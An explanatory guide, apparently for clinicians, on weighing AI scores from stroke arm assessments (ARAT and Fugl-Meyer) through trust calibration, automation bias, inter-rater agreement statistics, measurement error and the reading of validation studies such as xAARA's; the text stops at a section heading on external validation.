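# How clinicians should judge and use AI scores in patient assessment

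## What an AI assessment tool produces and what it means to trust it well

AI assessment tools take a recording, an image or a set of findings from a patient and produce an output such as a score on a movement test or the likelihood that a mole is a melanoma. The clinician then has to decide how much weight that output deserves. Researchers study this problem using the ideas of trust calibration and appropriate reliance, which come from earlier work on autopilots, ships' navigation systems and factory controls.

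A stroke survivor reaches for a wooden block, grasps it and lifts it onto a shelf. The lift takes four seconds, but the patient leans forward to manage it and loses contact with the back of the chair. The therapist scores the lift as 2, while software that analyses video of the same lift scores it as 3.

### The two arm tests

The therapist is giving the Action Research Arm Test (ARAT), which Ronald Lyle developed in 1981 to assess how well people can use an arm after brain damage. A patient scores 0 if they cannot do any part of the task, 1 if they do part of it, and 3 if they do it normally. Descriptions of a 2 vary. Strokengine's *Action Research Arm Test (ARAT)*, an online guide to the test, describes a patient who finishes the task but takes abnormally long. *Using Inertial Measurement Units and Electromyography to Quantify Movement* sets the limit for a normal performance at 5 seconds,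 and also gives a 2 if the patient has great difficulty or their trunk leaves the back of the chair. A quick lift done while leaning therefore fits a 3 under the first description but a 2 under the second.

Yozbatiran, Der-Yeghiaian and Cramer (2008) published a detailed manual in *A Standardized Approach to Performing the Action Research Arm Test* to reduce this variation between examiners and sites. Some remains because a therapist choosing between 2 and 3 still has to judge whether a movement looks normal, as Unger, Lambercy and colleagues (2026) point out in *Markerless Motion Capture in Routine Clinical Upper Limb Assessments*. They add that two patients can both score 2 for different reasons, one because a joint will not move far enough and the other because the movement is slow and effortful.

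The other relevant test is the arm section of the Fugl-Meyer Assessment. The ARAT mostly tests how patients handle objects, while the Fugl-Meyer measures impairment. It covers which movements of the shoulder, elbow, wrist and hand the patient can make, and whether they can make them separately or only in the fixed combinations (synergies) common after a stroke.

| | ARAT | Fugl-Meyer, arm section |
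|---|---|---|
| Items | 19 | 33 |
| Score per item | 0 to 3 | 0 to 2 |
| Maximum total | 57 | 66 |
| Maximum for each part | Grasp 18, grip 12, pinch 18, gross movement 9 | Shoulder, elbow and forearm 36, wrist 10, hand 14, coordination and speed 6 |

*Fugl-Meyer Assessment Upper Extremity*, the international manual by Alt Murphy, Hervé-Colas and colleagues (2026), forbids compensating with the trunk and requires an assessor who is unsure between two levels to choose the lower. Software that simply returns the level it rates most probable does not follow the second rule, so it can depart from the manual even when it measures the movement well.

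### What hangs on one point

A one-point difference on a single ARAT task can change the score for a whole group of tasks. Lyle ordered the tasks in each group by difficulty and let therapists skip some of them. The therapist starts with the hardest task, and a patient who scores 3 on it gets full marks for the group without trying the others. If the patient scores lower, the therapist moves to the easiest task. A 0 there gives the patient 0 for the group; otherwise, the therapist tests all the remaining tasks. According to Strokengine, the full test takes about 20 minutes, and this shortcut is meant to reduce that to 10 or less.

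Suppose the disputed lift is the hardest of the six grasp tasks, and the patient would lean during all six, scoring 2 on each. The therapist's 2 then leads to 12 points for grasp, while the software's 3 leads to 18. If the patient scores 33 points on the rest of the test, the total is either 45 or 51. *Accuracy and Reliability of Remote Categorization of Upper Limb Outcome After Stroke* sorts totals into Poor (0 to 12), Limited (13 to 33), Good (34 to 49) and Excellent (50 to 57), so the software's score moves this patient's outcome from Good to Excellent. These bands are a convention among researchers, and Strokengine describes the ARAT as having no cut-off scores.

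Fugl-Meyer totals are similarly important. *Upper limb motor recovery in chronic stroke* describes how researchers use them to decide who may enter a trial, group participants by severity and measure whether a treatment worked. In the clinic, the therapist also needs to know whether a patient has regained control of the arm or has learned to work around the loss, since the two call for different treatment. A patient who leans but has a 3 on the chart may lose therapy for the problem the therapist noticed.

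### The kinds of output

The software's 3 is an ordinal score, a grade on an ordered scale. *Enhancing Clinician Decision-Making via Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Expert Fusion for Stroke Rehabilitation* (Ahmed and Rikakis, 2026) describes xAARA, a research system of this kind that scores ARAT tasks from three camera views. It also scores four phases of the movement, lists likely faults in movement quality and gives a measure of its uncertainty. It refers uncertain cases to a clinician. On 788 exercises by 88 stroke survivors, xAARA's score matched the clinicians' consensus 94.2% of the time, and its errors were concentrated at the boundary between 2 and 3. Four clinicians who had no part in building it then reviewed 100 of its assessments each. They accepted every 0 and 1, and on average 98.8% of the 2s but only 67.0% of the 3s.

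Other tools return measurements, and the clinician does the grading. Unger and colleagues filmed ARAT sessions with three webcams and computed how far and how fast the joints moved and how much the trunk shifted. If a score of 3 were disputed, a therapist could look up how much the patient's trunk moved during that task.

A tool can also return a category. In *The Potential and Limitations of Vision-Language Models for Human Motion Understanding*, Li, Kamalakannan and colleagues (2025) had a small vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, sort rehabilitation videos into nine activities, such as combing hair or drinking. Such models take images and a written question and answer in free text. After the team tuned the instructions, the model chose the correct activity 77.5% of the time.

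Free text is the most flexible output and needs the most care, because somebody has to turn it into a score. Li and colleagues also tried this, by showing models videos of people doing Fugl-Meyer exercises, asking about each item, and combining the answers into an estimate of the total. The models got no item consistently right. They were open models from 2025 and newer ones have overtaken them, so the result is a poor guide to current systems. But fluent wording from any model, old or new, is not evidence that the score is correct.

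A risk estimate is a number showing how likely a condition is. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) used a skin-lesion tool that gives a melanoma score from 0 to 100 and a reliability score that measures how closely the image resembles those the model learned from. In one example, the melanoma score is 98 and the reliability score is 11. A reader who looks only at the 98 will think the score is well supported, even though the image is unlike most of those the model learned from.

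### Trust, reliance and two meanings of calibration

Trust is a clinician's belief about how reliable a tool is. Reliance is what the clinician does with the output, whether that is following it, adjusting to it or setting it aside. The distinction owes much to *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See. In their account, beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances permit. They treat reliance as behaviour and trust as an attitude based on beliefs, not as the belief itself.

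Whether people rely on a system often depends on circumstances as well as trust. Someone may trust a system but lack the time to switch it on. People also sometimes have to rely on a system they do not much trust, as Raees and Papangelis (2026) note in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*. For example, a therapist with a full waiting room might accept a score they doubt.

Calibrated trust matches how reliable the tool is for the kind of case at hand. It depends on what Lee and See call specificity, the degree to which trust attaches to a particular function or situation instead of the system as a whole. With xAARA, a therapist who knew the outside clinicians' verdicts would readily accept a 0 or a 1 but look again at a 3. A therapist who had heard only "94% accurate" would treat all four grades alike and trust the 3s too much.

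Model calibration is the agreement between a tool's confidence scores, which estimate how likely each output is to be correct, and its observed accuracy. If a tool is well calibrated, the outputs it gives 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. An engineer can check this using past cases, without a clinician. Calibrated trust, by contrast, is a property of the person using the tool, and either can exist without the other. For example, one therapist may follow every score from a well-calibrated tool, including those marked 55%. Another may have learned from experience to discount a tool that reports 99% confidence for everything.

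Ahmed and Rikakis report that their full system cut predictive uncertainty by 96.1% compared with a model trained on single clinicians' scores. A more confident system still needs a separate check for calibration, which is whether its confidence matches how often it is right.

### Where the idea of appropriate reliance came from

In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley described three ways people go wrong with automation. Misuse is relying on it too much, which leads people to monitor it poorly or make biased decisions. Disuse is neglecting it, which they said is commonly caused by false alarms. When designers set an alarm without considering how rare the condition is, most of the alarms turn out to be false, and operators stop responding. Abuse is when designers and managers automate a job without regard for the effect on the people left supervising it.

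Lee and See asked how to prevent both misuse and disuse. One of their examples of misuse is the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which ran aground after its navigation system malfunctioned and its crew let it drift off course for 24 hours. For disuse, they cite paper mills where operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit. Because more trust would have helped in the mills but done harm on the ship, they made appropriate reliance the goal and proposed to reach it by matching people's trust to the system's abilities.

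Studies of AI advice apply the same idea to individual cases, defining over-reliance as following the tool when it is wrong and under-reliance as rejecting it when it is right.

### Four outcomes of advice

Each piece of advice is right or wrong, and the clinician follows it or rejects it, which gives four possible outcomes. In practice, a therapist can also replay the video or repeat the task, but these four outcomes are enough to show where trust ratings mislead. In an invented example, a tool scores 100 lifts and gets 85 right. Two therapists use it on the same lifts. Both rate their trust in it at 9 out of 10, and both follow 90 of its scores.

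| Tool's score | Therapist's response | Outcome | Therapist A | Therapist B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Follows | Appropriate reliance | 83 | 77 |
| Right | Rejects | Under-reliance | 2 | 8 |
| Wrong | Follows | Over-reliance | 7 | 13 |
| Wrong | Rejects | Appropriate rejection | 8 | 2 |

If a therapist who rejects a wrong score always replaces it with the right one, Therapist A finishes with 91 correct scores and Therapist B with 79. The tool alone would have got 85 right, so B would have done better by accepting all its scores. The two therapists differ in which ten scores they rejected, and neither a questionnaire about trust nor a log of how often each agreed with the tool would reveal that difference.

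Raees and Papangelis make the same criticism of the research, that agreement with an AI can mean either that the advice persuaded someone or only that the person had already reached the same answer. They reviewed 22 experiments that did measure appropriate reliance, but 20 used novices, so the findings may not carry over to experienced therapists.

A trusting temperament does not make someone a careless user either. Lee and See cite an experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman (1993) in which, when the automation's reliability stayed constant, people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation caught 53.4% of its failures, compared with 18.7% for people who scored low. Lee and See tentatively suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to what the system can do. This is only one laboratory result, but it is a reason not to use questionnaires to identify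 risky users.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated advice without checking it enough, or to miss what it fails to flag for the same reason. Ventura and colleagues describe the two kinds of error that result. In an error of commission, the person acts on wrong advice. For example, the therapist who saw the patient lean changes the 2 to a 3 because the software returned a 3. This is over-reliance, which appears in the table above.

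An error of omission occurs when a clinician misses something because the tool did not flag it. Suppose a clinic uses software to pick out recordings that need a second look, and the therapists stop watching the others. If a patient compensates with the trunk and the software does not flag the recording, nobody sees the compensation. The software gave no advice to accept or reject, so a record of accepted and rejected scores will not show the error. To find such errors, somebody has to check a sample of the cases that the tool did not flag.

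The bias can also affect the evidence about a tool. The four outside clinicians who reviewed xAARA's output were judging assessments already in front of them, so some of their agreement may be deference. They might have accepted fewer of the 3s if they had scored the videos first.

Counting the four outcomes assumes that someone can say which scores were right. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, object that the idea of calibrated trust has spread from problems with a correct answer that people can find to decisions where the goals and options are unsettled. Choosing a course of therapy is often the second kind of decision. Scoring a lift from 0 to 3 is much closer to the first kind, and the four outcomes suit it well over most of the scale, but least well between 2 and 3. Whether the software was wrong about the leaning patient depends on which definition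 of a 2 the clinic uses and whose judgement it accepts as the standard.

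## How accurate the tool must be: setting the baseline

Clinicians sometimes score the same patient differently, so a tool's score cannot always match all of theirs. If one therapist watching the leaning patient would give a 2 and another a 3, the software's score will differ from at least one of theirs. Before judging a tool's accuracy, a clinic therefore needs to know how often two clinicians working without it give the same patient the same score.

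A tool's rate of agreement with a therapist means little until the clinic knows how often two therapists agree with each other. Suppose a company reports that its software matches a therapist's score on 85% of tasks. If two therapists match each other on 95% of the same tasks, the software is a poor substitute for a colleague. If they match on only 85%, the software differs from the therapist about as often as a colleague would.

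### Percentage agreement and kappa

Percentage agreement is the share of cases in which two clinicians give the same score. It is easy to understand, but it can look high because most patients get the same score. Two clinicians who gave nearly everyone a 3 would agree most of the time even if neither watched the patients. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by estimating how much agreement chance would produce.

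In an invented example, two therapists score 100 lifts, and every score is a 2 or a 3.

| | Therapist B gives 2 | Therapist B gives 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapist A gives 2 | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Therapist A gives 3 | 15 | 65 | 80 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

They agree on 15 + 65 = 80 lifts, or 80%. To estimate chance agreement, imagine that each therapist hands out scores at random but keeps the same overall proportions. Therapist A gives a 3 to 80% of lifts and Therapist B to 70%, so both would give a 3 on 0.80 × 0.70 = 56% of lifts. Both would give a 2 on 0.20 × 0.30 = 6%. Chance agreement is therefore 62%. Kappa divides the agreement the therapists achieved beyond chance by the most they could have achieved:

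kappa = (0.80 − 0.62) / (1 − 0.62) = 0.18 / 0.38 = 0.47

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Researchers often call values from 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial" and higher ones "almost perfect". These labels are conventions, and a "substantial" kappa may be too low for some clinical decisions.

Kappa becomes misleading when almost every patient gets the same score. In *Interrater reliability of the Fugl-Meyer Motor assessment in stroke patients* (Wiesner, Schwarz and colleagues, 2024), a physician and a physiotherapist scored videos of 50 patients. They agreed 98% of the time on the biceps reflex item, yet kappa was 0.00. This happens when one assessor gives all 50 patients the same score and the other scores just one patient differently. Chance agreement is then also 98%, and kappa measures only agreement beyond chance. Wiesner and colleagues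 also calculated Gwet's coefficient, which is less sensitive to lopsided scores, and got 0.98 for the same item. A clinic should ask for the percentage agreement and the number of patients at each score as well as kappa.

Weighted kappa counts small disagreements less than large ones. With the common quadratic weights on a scale from 0 to 3, a one-point disagreement counts a ninth as much as a three-point one. This suits a study of overall reliability, but it is less helpful to a therapist worried about the boundary between 2 and 3, because a disagreement between those scores is only one point and so gets little weight.

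### How often therapists disagree about the ARAT

Ahmed and Rikakis had two of five physical therapists independently score each recording. The two therapists gave different scores on 124 of 904 tasks (13.7%), with a kappa of 0.748. If both figures describe the same scores, chance alone would have produced agreement on about 46% of tasks, so the raw agreement of 86.3% somewhat overstates how consistently the therapists scored. When they scored the separate phases of each movement, such as the grasp or the release, they differed on 615 of 3,402 phases (18.1%), with a kappa of 0.699.

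A poor view is unlikely to explain much of this. *Data Acquisition Through Participatory Design for Automated Rehabilitation Assessment* (Ahmed, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes the recording system, which filmed patients from several angles and magnified the hand. Therapists could switch views and slow the video down. A therapist scoring in the clinic can move around the patient but cannot replay an attempt.

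Agreement was lowest on movement quality, where the therapists marked which of twelve faults were present. Kappa ranged from 0.273 to 0.666 depending on the fault. Two therapists could both score a movement 2 and still disagree about what was wrong with it. When a tool flags a fault that the therapist did not see, the therapist should remember that a colleague might well have marked a different one too.

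Raters sometimes find it easier to agree on movement quality. In *A reliable and valid assessment of upper limb movement quality after stroke*, two therapists rated 30 people with chronic stroke performing a drinking task, and weighted kappas ranged from 0.71 to 1.0. That assessment covers one everyday task, whereas the twelve faults had to apply across the ARAT's varied tasks. The two sets of kappas are also not directly comparable, because weighting usually raises kappa when most disagreements are small.

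The same caution applies to older ARAT studies, whose results look much more reassuring. In *The Intra- and Interrater Reliability of the Action Research Arm Test*, Van der Lee, De Groot and colleagues (2001) had two experienced raters score videos of 20 patients and found a median weighted kappa of 0.93 for single tasks. The raters never differed by more than one point on a task, and weighted kappa penalizes such small disagreements less than large ones.

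Published figures depend heavily on the raters and the statistic, so a clinic is better off measuring its own baseline. It can do this by having two clinicians score the same recordings without seeing each other's scores. Wiesner and colleagues chose 50 patients because methodologists recommend about that many for estimating kappa.

### Why totals agree better than single items

Wiesner and colleagues measured agreement between two assessors in ESTREL, a Swiss trial of whether the drug levodopa improves recovery after stroke. Each assessor had taken a four-hour Fugl-Meyer course at least twice and had given the test at least 50 times. Their agreement on the total arm score was 0.98, where 1 is perfect. On individual arm and leg items, they gave the same score a median of 77% of the time, but only 44% of the time for one shoulder movement.

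The 0.98 is an intraclass correlation (ICC), which researchers use for scores with many possible values. It is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between patients:

ICC = variance between patients / (variance between patients + variance from raters and random error)

Totals do well on this measure partly because disagreements cancel out. Suppose two assessors differ by one point on 8 of the 33 arm items. If each is equally likely to give the higher score on any item, their totals will usually be within about 3 points of each other (the square root of 8 is 2.8). But if one assessor always gives the lower score, the totals will differ by 8 points.

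The ICC also depends on how much patients differ from one another. The patients in the study by Van der Lee and colleagues varied widely, with a standard deviation of 12.5 ARAT points at entry to the trial (a variance of about 156). Their raters' disagreements imply an error variance of roughly 1.5, which gives an ICC of 156 / 157.5, or 0.99, the same as the team found. On a ward where patients are all at a similar stage and the standard deviation is only 3 points, the same raters making the same errors would have an ICC of 9 / 10.5, or 0.86.

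A company that reports an ICC of 0.98 for its tool's totals has therefore shown little about scores on single tasks. Software errors also may not cancel out in the total. A tool that overlooks trunk movement will repeatedly give some patients a 3 instead of a 2, and these errors all raise the total. Differences between human raters can also add up. One patient in the Dutch study moved quickly, always within the time limit, but the second rater marked several tasks down for inappropriate trunk and shoulder movements, and the two raters' totals differed by 6 points.

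### How the reference standard limits the tool

Developers usually train a tool on clinicians' scores and then test it against more scores of the same kind, so errors in those scores affect both training and testing.

If each task has one right score, at least one therapist was wrong on each of the 124 disputed tasks. That makes at least 124 wrong scores out of the 1,808 the therapists gave, or 6.9%, and any mistakes they both made would raise that figure. A perfect tool marked against one therapist at a time would therefore appear to be wrong at least 6.9% of the time on average. A tool that matched a single therapist 98% of the time would be suspicious, because it would probably have learned that therapist's habits.

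Ahmed and Rikakis saw something similar when they tested their models on the disputed tasks, which they had kept out of the training data. A simple combination of the models matched one rater on 98.4% of those tasks and the other on 1.6%. For a calibrated version, the split was 68.6% to 31.5%. Both versions always matched at least one rater, so a company could truthfully say that either one gives scores an expert had endorsed.

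The team also measured how better labels, meaning the clinicians' scores from which the model learned, affected its performance when the software stayed the same. When they replaced standard scores from single clinicians with a richer form of annotation they had designed with therapists, accuracy rose from 78.6% to 87.4% and kappa from 0.615 to 0.847.

For the richer annotation, assistants cut each video into phases before two therapists scored the whole task, each phase and the faults within it. The researchers estimated how uncertain the correct task score remained, on a scale from 0 (certainty) to 1.386 (all four grades equally likely). The estimate was 0.459 when one therapist followed the standard protocol, 0.147 when two therapists reviewed recordings from several angles, and 0.036 when the movement was also divided into phases. These figures come from a statistical model of the labels,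 so the therapists may still have disagreed.

The 8.8-percentage-point improvement may overstate how much more the model learned. Cleaner labels also make the test of the model more reliable, so its measured accuracy can rise even if its scores don't change. Even so, the result suggests that buyers should pay as much attention to who scored the training videos as to the software's design.

Such labels take many hours to produce. The therapists took an average of 2.7 minutes to score each task, so two scores for each of 904 tasks would take about 81 hours. That excludes the design work, which *A methodology for integrating AI into embodied human intelligence* (Ahmed and Rikakis, 2026) describes as part of a 12-month project with 10 clinicians and 105 stroke survivors.

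### Measurement error and real change

Therapists often use the ARAT to see whether a patient has improved, so they need two thresholds for judging a change in score. The minimal detectable change is the smallest change that is unlikely to be measurement error. The minimal important difference is the smallest change that matters to the patient or to the treatment.

The first comes from the standard error of measurement (SEM), which expresses the typical error of one score in points:

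SEM = standard deviation of scores × √(1 − ICC)

minimal detectable change = 1.96 × √2 × SEM

The formula includes √2 because a change compares two scores, each with its own error, and 1.96 sets the confidence level at 95%. Sakamoto, Hamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability and validity of a newly developed Action Research Arm Test*, found an SEM of 0.685 points between two therapists scoring the same sessions, which gives a minimal detectable change of 1.9 points, rounded to 2 in the paper. Their therapists worked at one Tokyo hospital and had an average of ten years' experience, so a less experienced team should expect a larger minimal detectable change.

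Researchers set the minimal important difference in two main ways, according to *The minimal clinically important difference of the Participation Measurement Scale*. Distribution-based methods use statistics of the scores themselves, such as the standard error of measurement (SEM). Anchor-based methods compare the change in score with an outside measure of change, such as a clinician's rating of disability.

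Van der Lee and colleagues used neither method to set the best-known figure for the ARAT. They chose 10% of the 57-point scale, or 5.7 points, drawing on clinical experience and estimates for other measures, but called the choice arbitrary. A 2025 trial, *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Immersive Virtual Reality Rehabilitation Games*, still used a similar figure, 6 points. Other researchers set the figure much higher. *Changes in arm-hand function and arm-hand skill performance in patients after stroke* uses 12 points when the stroke has affected the dominant arm.

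| ARAT total | Points | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Range expected to hold 95% of differences between two raters | −2.35 to 3.85 | Van der Lee and colleagues |
| Standard error of measurement, two raters | 0.685 | Sakamoto and colleagues |
| Minimal detectable change, two raters | 2 | Sakamoto and colleagues |
| Minimal important difference, 10% of the scale | 5.7 | Van der Lee and colleagues |
| Minimal important difference, affected dominant arm | 12 | *Changes in arm-hand function and arm-hand skill performance in patients after stroke* |

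The leaning patient shows how easily a software error could cross these thresholds. The one disputed point can add 6 to the total because of the rule that lets therapists skip easier tasks. If the therapist scored the patient last month and the software does so today, the chart will show an important improvement in an arm that has not changed. Van der Lee and colleagues asked their patients to attempt all 19 tasks, so their figures do not include errors multiplied by the skipping rule.

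### From the decision to a tolerable error

A clinic can work backwards from these thresholds to find how accurate the tool must be. If it changes a patient's therapy when the ARAT total rises by 6 points, the tool's SEM must be no more than 6 / (1.96 × √2), or about 2.2 points, to distinguish that change from random error. If the clinic acts only on a 12-point change, it can accept an SEM of up to 4.3 points. The calculation covers random error only. A tool that always scores 3 points too high will still measure change correctly if the clinic uses it on both occasions, but not if a therapist scored the first assessment.

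For single scores, the kind of mistake matters as well as the number of mistakes. If a tool gives a 3 to a patient who compensates with the trunk, the patient may lose therapy for that problem. If it gives a 2 to a patient who moves normally, the patient may spend a session on exercises they do not need. A clinic that considers the first mistake four times as bad can count it as four of the second. The figures in the table are invented.

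| Per 100 lifts | False 3s | False 2s | Accuracy | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Therapists without a tool | 3 | 5 | 92% | 17 |
| Tool X | 5 | 1 | 94% | 21 |
| Tool Y | 1 | 9 | 90% | 13 |

Tool X is the most accurate and does the most harm, while Tool Y is the least accurate and does the least. The clinic should not tolerate a harm score above the therapists' own 17 from a tool working alone, unless the tool has another benefit, such as saving time.

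Clinicians may find it hard to say whether a missed compensation is exactly four times as bad as an unnecessary session, but they may not need an exact ratio. In this example, all three rows total 11 points when a false 3 counts twice as much as a false 2. The staff need only agree on whether a false 3 is more than twice as bad, which makes Tool Y best, or less than twice as bad, which makes Tool X best.

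To fill in such a table, the clinic needs a better reference than one therapist's score, such as a judgment agreed on by a small panel. It also needs enough cases of each kind, which are hard to collect when the most harmful mistakes are rare.

### How accurate a tool must be for different nurses

The table treats the tool as if it worked alone. In practice, a clinician decides whether to follow each output, so the errors that reach patients also depend on how much clinicians rely on the tool. *Theoretical Exploration of Error Thresholds for Clinical AI Decision Support in Nursing* (Tajima, 2026) uses a simulation to estimate how accurate a tool must be given that reliance.

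In the main version, a patient suffers an error when the tool is wrong and the nurse follows it:

error rate = reliance × (1 − accuracy)

Reliance here is the share of the tool's outputs that the nurse follows. It rises with the tool's accuracy and the complexity of the task, and in most conditions it falls with the nurse's experience. For a new nurse doing a highly complex task with a 90% accurate tool, the model estimates that the nurse follows about 94% of outputs. Since 10% of outputs are wrong, about 9.4% of decisions are wrong. Tajima then found the lowest accuracy that would keep errors under various limits.

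| Nurse and task | Accuracy for under 5% errors | For under 10% | For under 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No experience, high complexity | 94.9% | 89.4% | 77.9% |
| No experience, low complexity | 92.5% | 84.5% | 67.0% |
| Ten years, high complexity | 94.2% | 87.9% | 74.0% |
| Ten years, low complexity | 90.9% | 80.6% | 53.9% |

With a lenient error limit of 20%, the required accuracy varies by 24 percentage points depending on who uses the tool and for what. With a limit of 5%, it varies by only 4 points, because the tool must be almost free of errors whoever uses it.

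Tajima estimated the link between accuracy and reliance from nine data points in three experiments, in which 3,502 online workers, not nurses, used software to predict whether people at speed-dating events would want to meet again. Tajima did not estimate the effects of experience and complexity from these data, but chose their direction and size after reading other research. The finding that less experienced nurses need a more accurate tool is therefore largely an assumption of the model. It has some clinical support from a study Tajima cites, in which 223 physicians and nurses judged wounds and those with longer experience made more accurate decisions.

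The experiments also measured reliance by how often people's final answers matched the software's, the practice that Raees and Papangelis criticise. Tajima's main version assumes that nurses follow wrong advice as readily as right advice. But the required accuracy depends more on whether clinicians catch a tool's mistakes than on anything in the table. When Tajima halved the errors that came from following wrong advice, the accuracy needed to keep a new nurse's errors on complex tasks under 20% fell from 77.9% to 51.6%.

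Another version of the model allowed for nurses' own mistakes when they overrule the tool. For experienced nurses on simple tasks, even a perfect tool could not keep errors under 10% if the nurses' own judgement was right 70% of the time or less. In the model, these nurses rejected about 43% of a perfect tool's advice, and some of the decisions they made instead were wrong.

A simulation like this can show what follows from its assumptions and which of them matter most. It cannot establish that 89% accuracy is safe for a hospital, and Tajima describes the thresholds as illustrative. The article also puts general-purpose language models at 50% to 70% accuracy on complex clinical tasks, based on two papers from 2024. Much stronger models have appeared since then, so its predicted error rates of 26% to 41% for new nurses on complex tasks do not apply to current systems.

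The 89% threshold would also be a problem for ARAT scoring. The therapists who scored the recordings for Ahmed and Rikakis agreed with each other on only 86.3% of tasks, so a second qualified therapist would fail if marked against the first one's scores.

### What regulators require

Neither US nor EU rules set a general pass mark for the accuracy of clinical AI.

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that counts as a medical device. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some decision support software, but only if it does not analyse medical images or signals and clinicians can review the basis for its recommendations themselves. The FDA explains how it interprets these conditions in its guidance on clinical decision support software, revised in January 2026. Software that scores a patient's movement from video would probably not qualify for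 the exemption.

In draft guidance issued in January 2025, the FDA asks manufacturers of AI-enabled devices to explain how they established the reference standard and to report performance for relevant patient groups, with the uncertainty around each figure. The guidance sets no minimum accuracy, and the level the FDA accepts depends on the device's purpose and the harm its errors could cause.

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and manufacturers must state that level and how they measured it in the instructions for use. The Act also requires oversight by people who can understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias and override its output. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, a July 2026 article in The National Law Review, reports that an amendment has postponed these duties until 2 December 2027, or until 2 August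 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices.

Tajima notes that regulators do not usually ask manufacturers to justify a tool's accuracy for a particular kind of user and task. A manufacturer can therefore meet its legal duties with one overall accuracy figure, measured on patients and clinicians very different from the buying clinic's. The clinic can still ask how often the clinicians who supplied the reference scores agreed with each other.

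## Reading the validation evidence

In a validation study, researchers run a tool on a set of patients and compare its output with a reference standard, the judgement or test that decides whether each output was right. The result is often a single figure, such as xAARA's 94.2%. It holds for the patients, raters and methods behind it, and a clinic that differs in any of these should expect a different figure. Six questions help a clinician judge how far it carries over:

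1. Which patients took part?
2. Who set the reference standard?
3. Did any patient supply data for both training and testing?
4. Did the researchers test the tool on patients from another place or period?
5. How accurate was the tool at each level of severity?
6. Had the reviewers seen the tool's score before they judged?

The order of the questions matters because a poor answer to an early one undermines the later figures. For example, if a tool was trained on the same patients used to test it, its accuracy at each level of severity is little evidence of how it will perform on new patients.

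### Which patients took part

Ahmed and Rikakis enrolled 105 stroke survivors, aged 23 to 93, for their June 2026 study of xAARA. They classed 38 as severe, 38 as moderate, 22 as mild and 7 as recovered. Nearly three-quarters were in the two most impaired groups, so the sample may represent patients on a hospital ward better than those at an outpatient clinic for people with mild strokes.

The 94.2% comes from the 88 of 105 patients who had complete scores from more than one therapist. The team does not report their severity separately. If the other 17 had incomplete scores because their movements were hard to judge, leaving them out made the test easier.

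The 88 patients contributed 788 exercises, or about nine each, which is less than half of the 19 ARAT tasks. The study therefore measures accuracy on single tasks and does not report the accuracy of a patient's total score.

The patients a study excludes can matter as much as those it includes. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Wearable Intelligent Machine Learning Rehabilitation Assessment for Stroke Patients*, tested a system that estimates Fugl-Meyer totals from sensors worn on the arm and leg. Its totals followed the physicians' closely in 120 patients at two Chinese hospitals. But the study included only people aged 30 to 75 who had had a stroke 15 to 180 days earlier, and it excluded anyone with a joint contracture, severe arthritis, an amputation, blindness, deafness or a cognitive disorder that prevented the test. The result doesn't show how well the system would score an 80-year-old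 with an arthritic shoulder. Ahmed and Rikakis list no exclusion criteria, so a clinic would have to ask them whether such patients took part.

### Who set the reference standard

Two therapists scored each of xAARA's recordings, which makes a stronger reference than one therapist's score. Ahmed and Rikakis describe the 94.2% as agreement with the clinicians' consensus, but they do not explain what counted as consensus on the 124 of 904 tasks where the therapists disagreed.

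The team does not report whether the 788 test exercises include these disputed tasks. Taking 124 from 904 leaves 780, which is close to 788, so most of the disputed tasks may be missing. If so, the test was easier for xAARA than clinical use would be, because clinical use includes ambiguous patients.

To estimate roughly how much this could matter, suppose xAARA is right on 94.2% of the 780 undisputed tasks. On the disputed tasks it matched one therapist or the other, so it would agree with each therapist about half the time.

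accuracy on all 904 tasks = (0.942 × 780 + 0.5 × 124) / 904 = 88%

The two therapists agreed with each other on 86.3% of tasks. On this reading, xAARA matches a therapist about as often as a second therapist does. That would still be a good result, but a buyer comparing 94.2% with 86.3% would wrongly conclude that the software is much more consistent than the staff.

Matching one of the two therapists on every disputed task is a weak standard. Nearly all the disagreements were between neighbouring grades, and a program that gave every patient a 2 would match one therapist in all of those except where the scores were 0 and 1. A useful test of the disputed tasks would need a better reference, such as a panel that watched each video again and agreed on a score.

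### Whether training and testing shared patients

Software can learn to recognise a patient as well as a movement. Someone who scores 2 on one lift will often score 2 on the next, so a model trained on the first video can score the second correctly by recognising the person's posture, chair or clothing. Its accuracy will then fall on patients it was not trained on.

Ahmed and Rikakis guarded against this with grouped cross-validation. They divided the patients into groups, keeping all of a patient's recordings in the same group. They then trained the models on all but one group, tested them on the group left out, and repeated the process until every group had been used for testing.

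Ahmed and Rikakis (2025) used a weaker design to test their previous system, described in *Automated ARAT Scoring Using Multimodal Video Analysis*. They reported 89.0% accuracy on 500 video segments from 50 patients. They split the segments at random, 80% for training and 20% for testing, and describe no step to keep each patient's segments in the same set. With ten segments per patient, the chance that a test segment came from a patient absent from the training data is about one in two million (0.2 to the power of 9). They also used accuracy on the test segments to weight each model and camera view, then reported accuracy on those same segments.

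That system only had to tell movements scored 2 from those scored 3, and the team included equal numbers of each, so guessing would have been right half the time. The 2026 test is stricter because it separates the patients, but it is also easier because it includes the 0s and 1s, which are simpler to score. It is therefore hard to say how much of the rise from 89.0% in 2025 to 94.2% in 2026 reflects better software.

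Even with grouped cross-validation, the test patients can influence the result through the team's design choices. In March 2026, Ahmed and Rikakis reported that an earlier set of models agreed with clinicians on 90.8% of exercises in a project that also involved 105 stroke survivors. When a team sees its results, improves the design and tests again on the same people, the design gradually comes to suit those people, even if no model trains on its own test patients. Only a test on new patients can show how much of the improvement will hold for other patients.

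### Whether the validation was external

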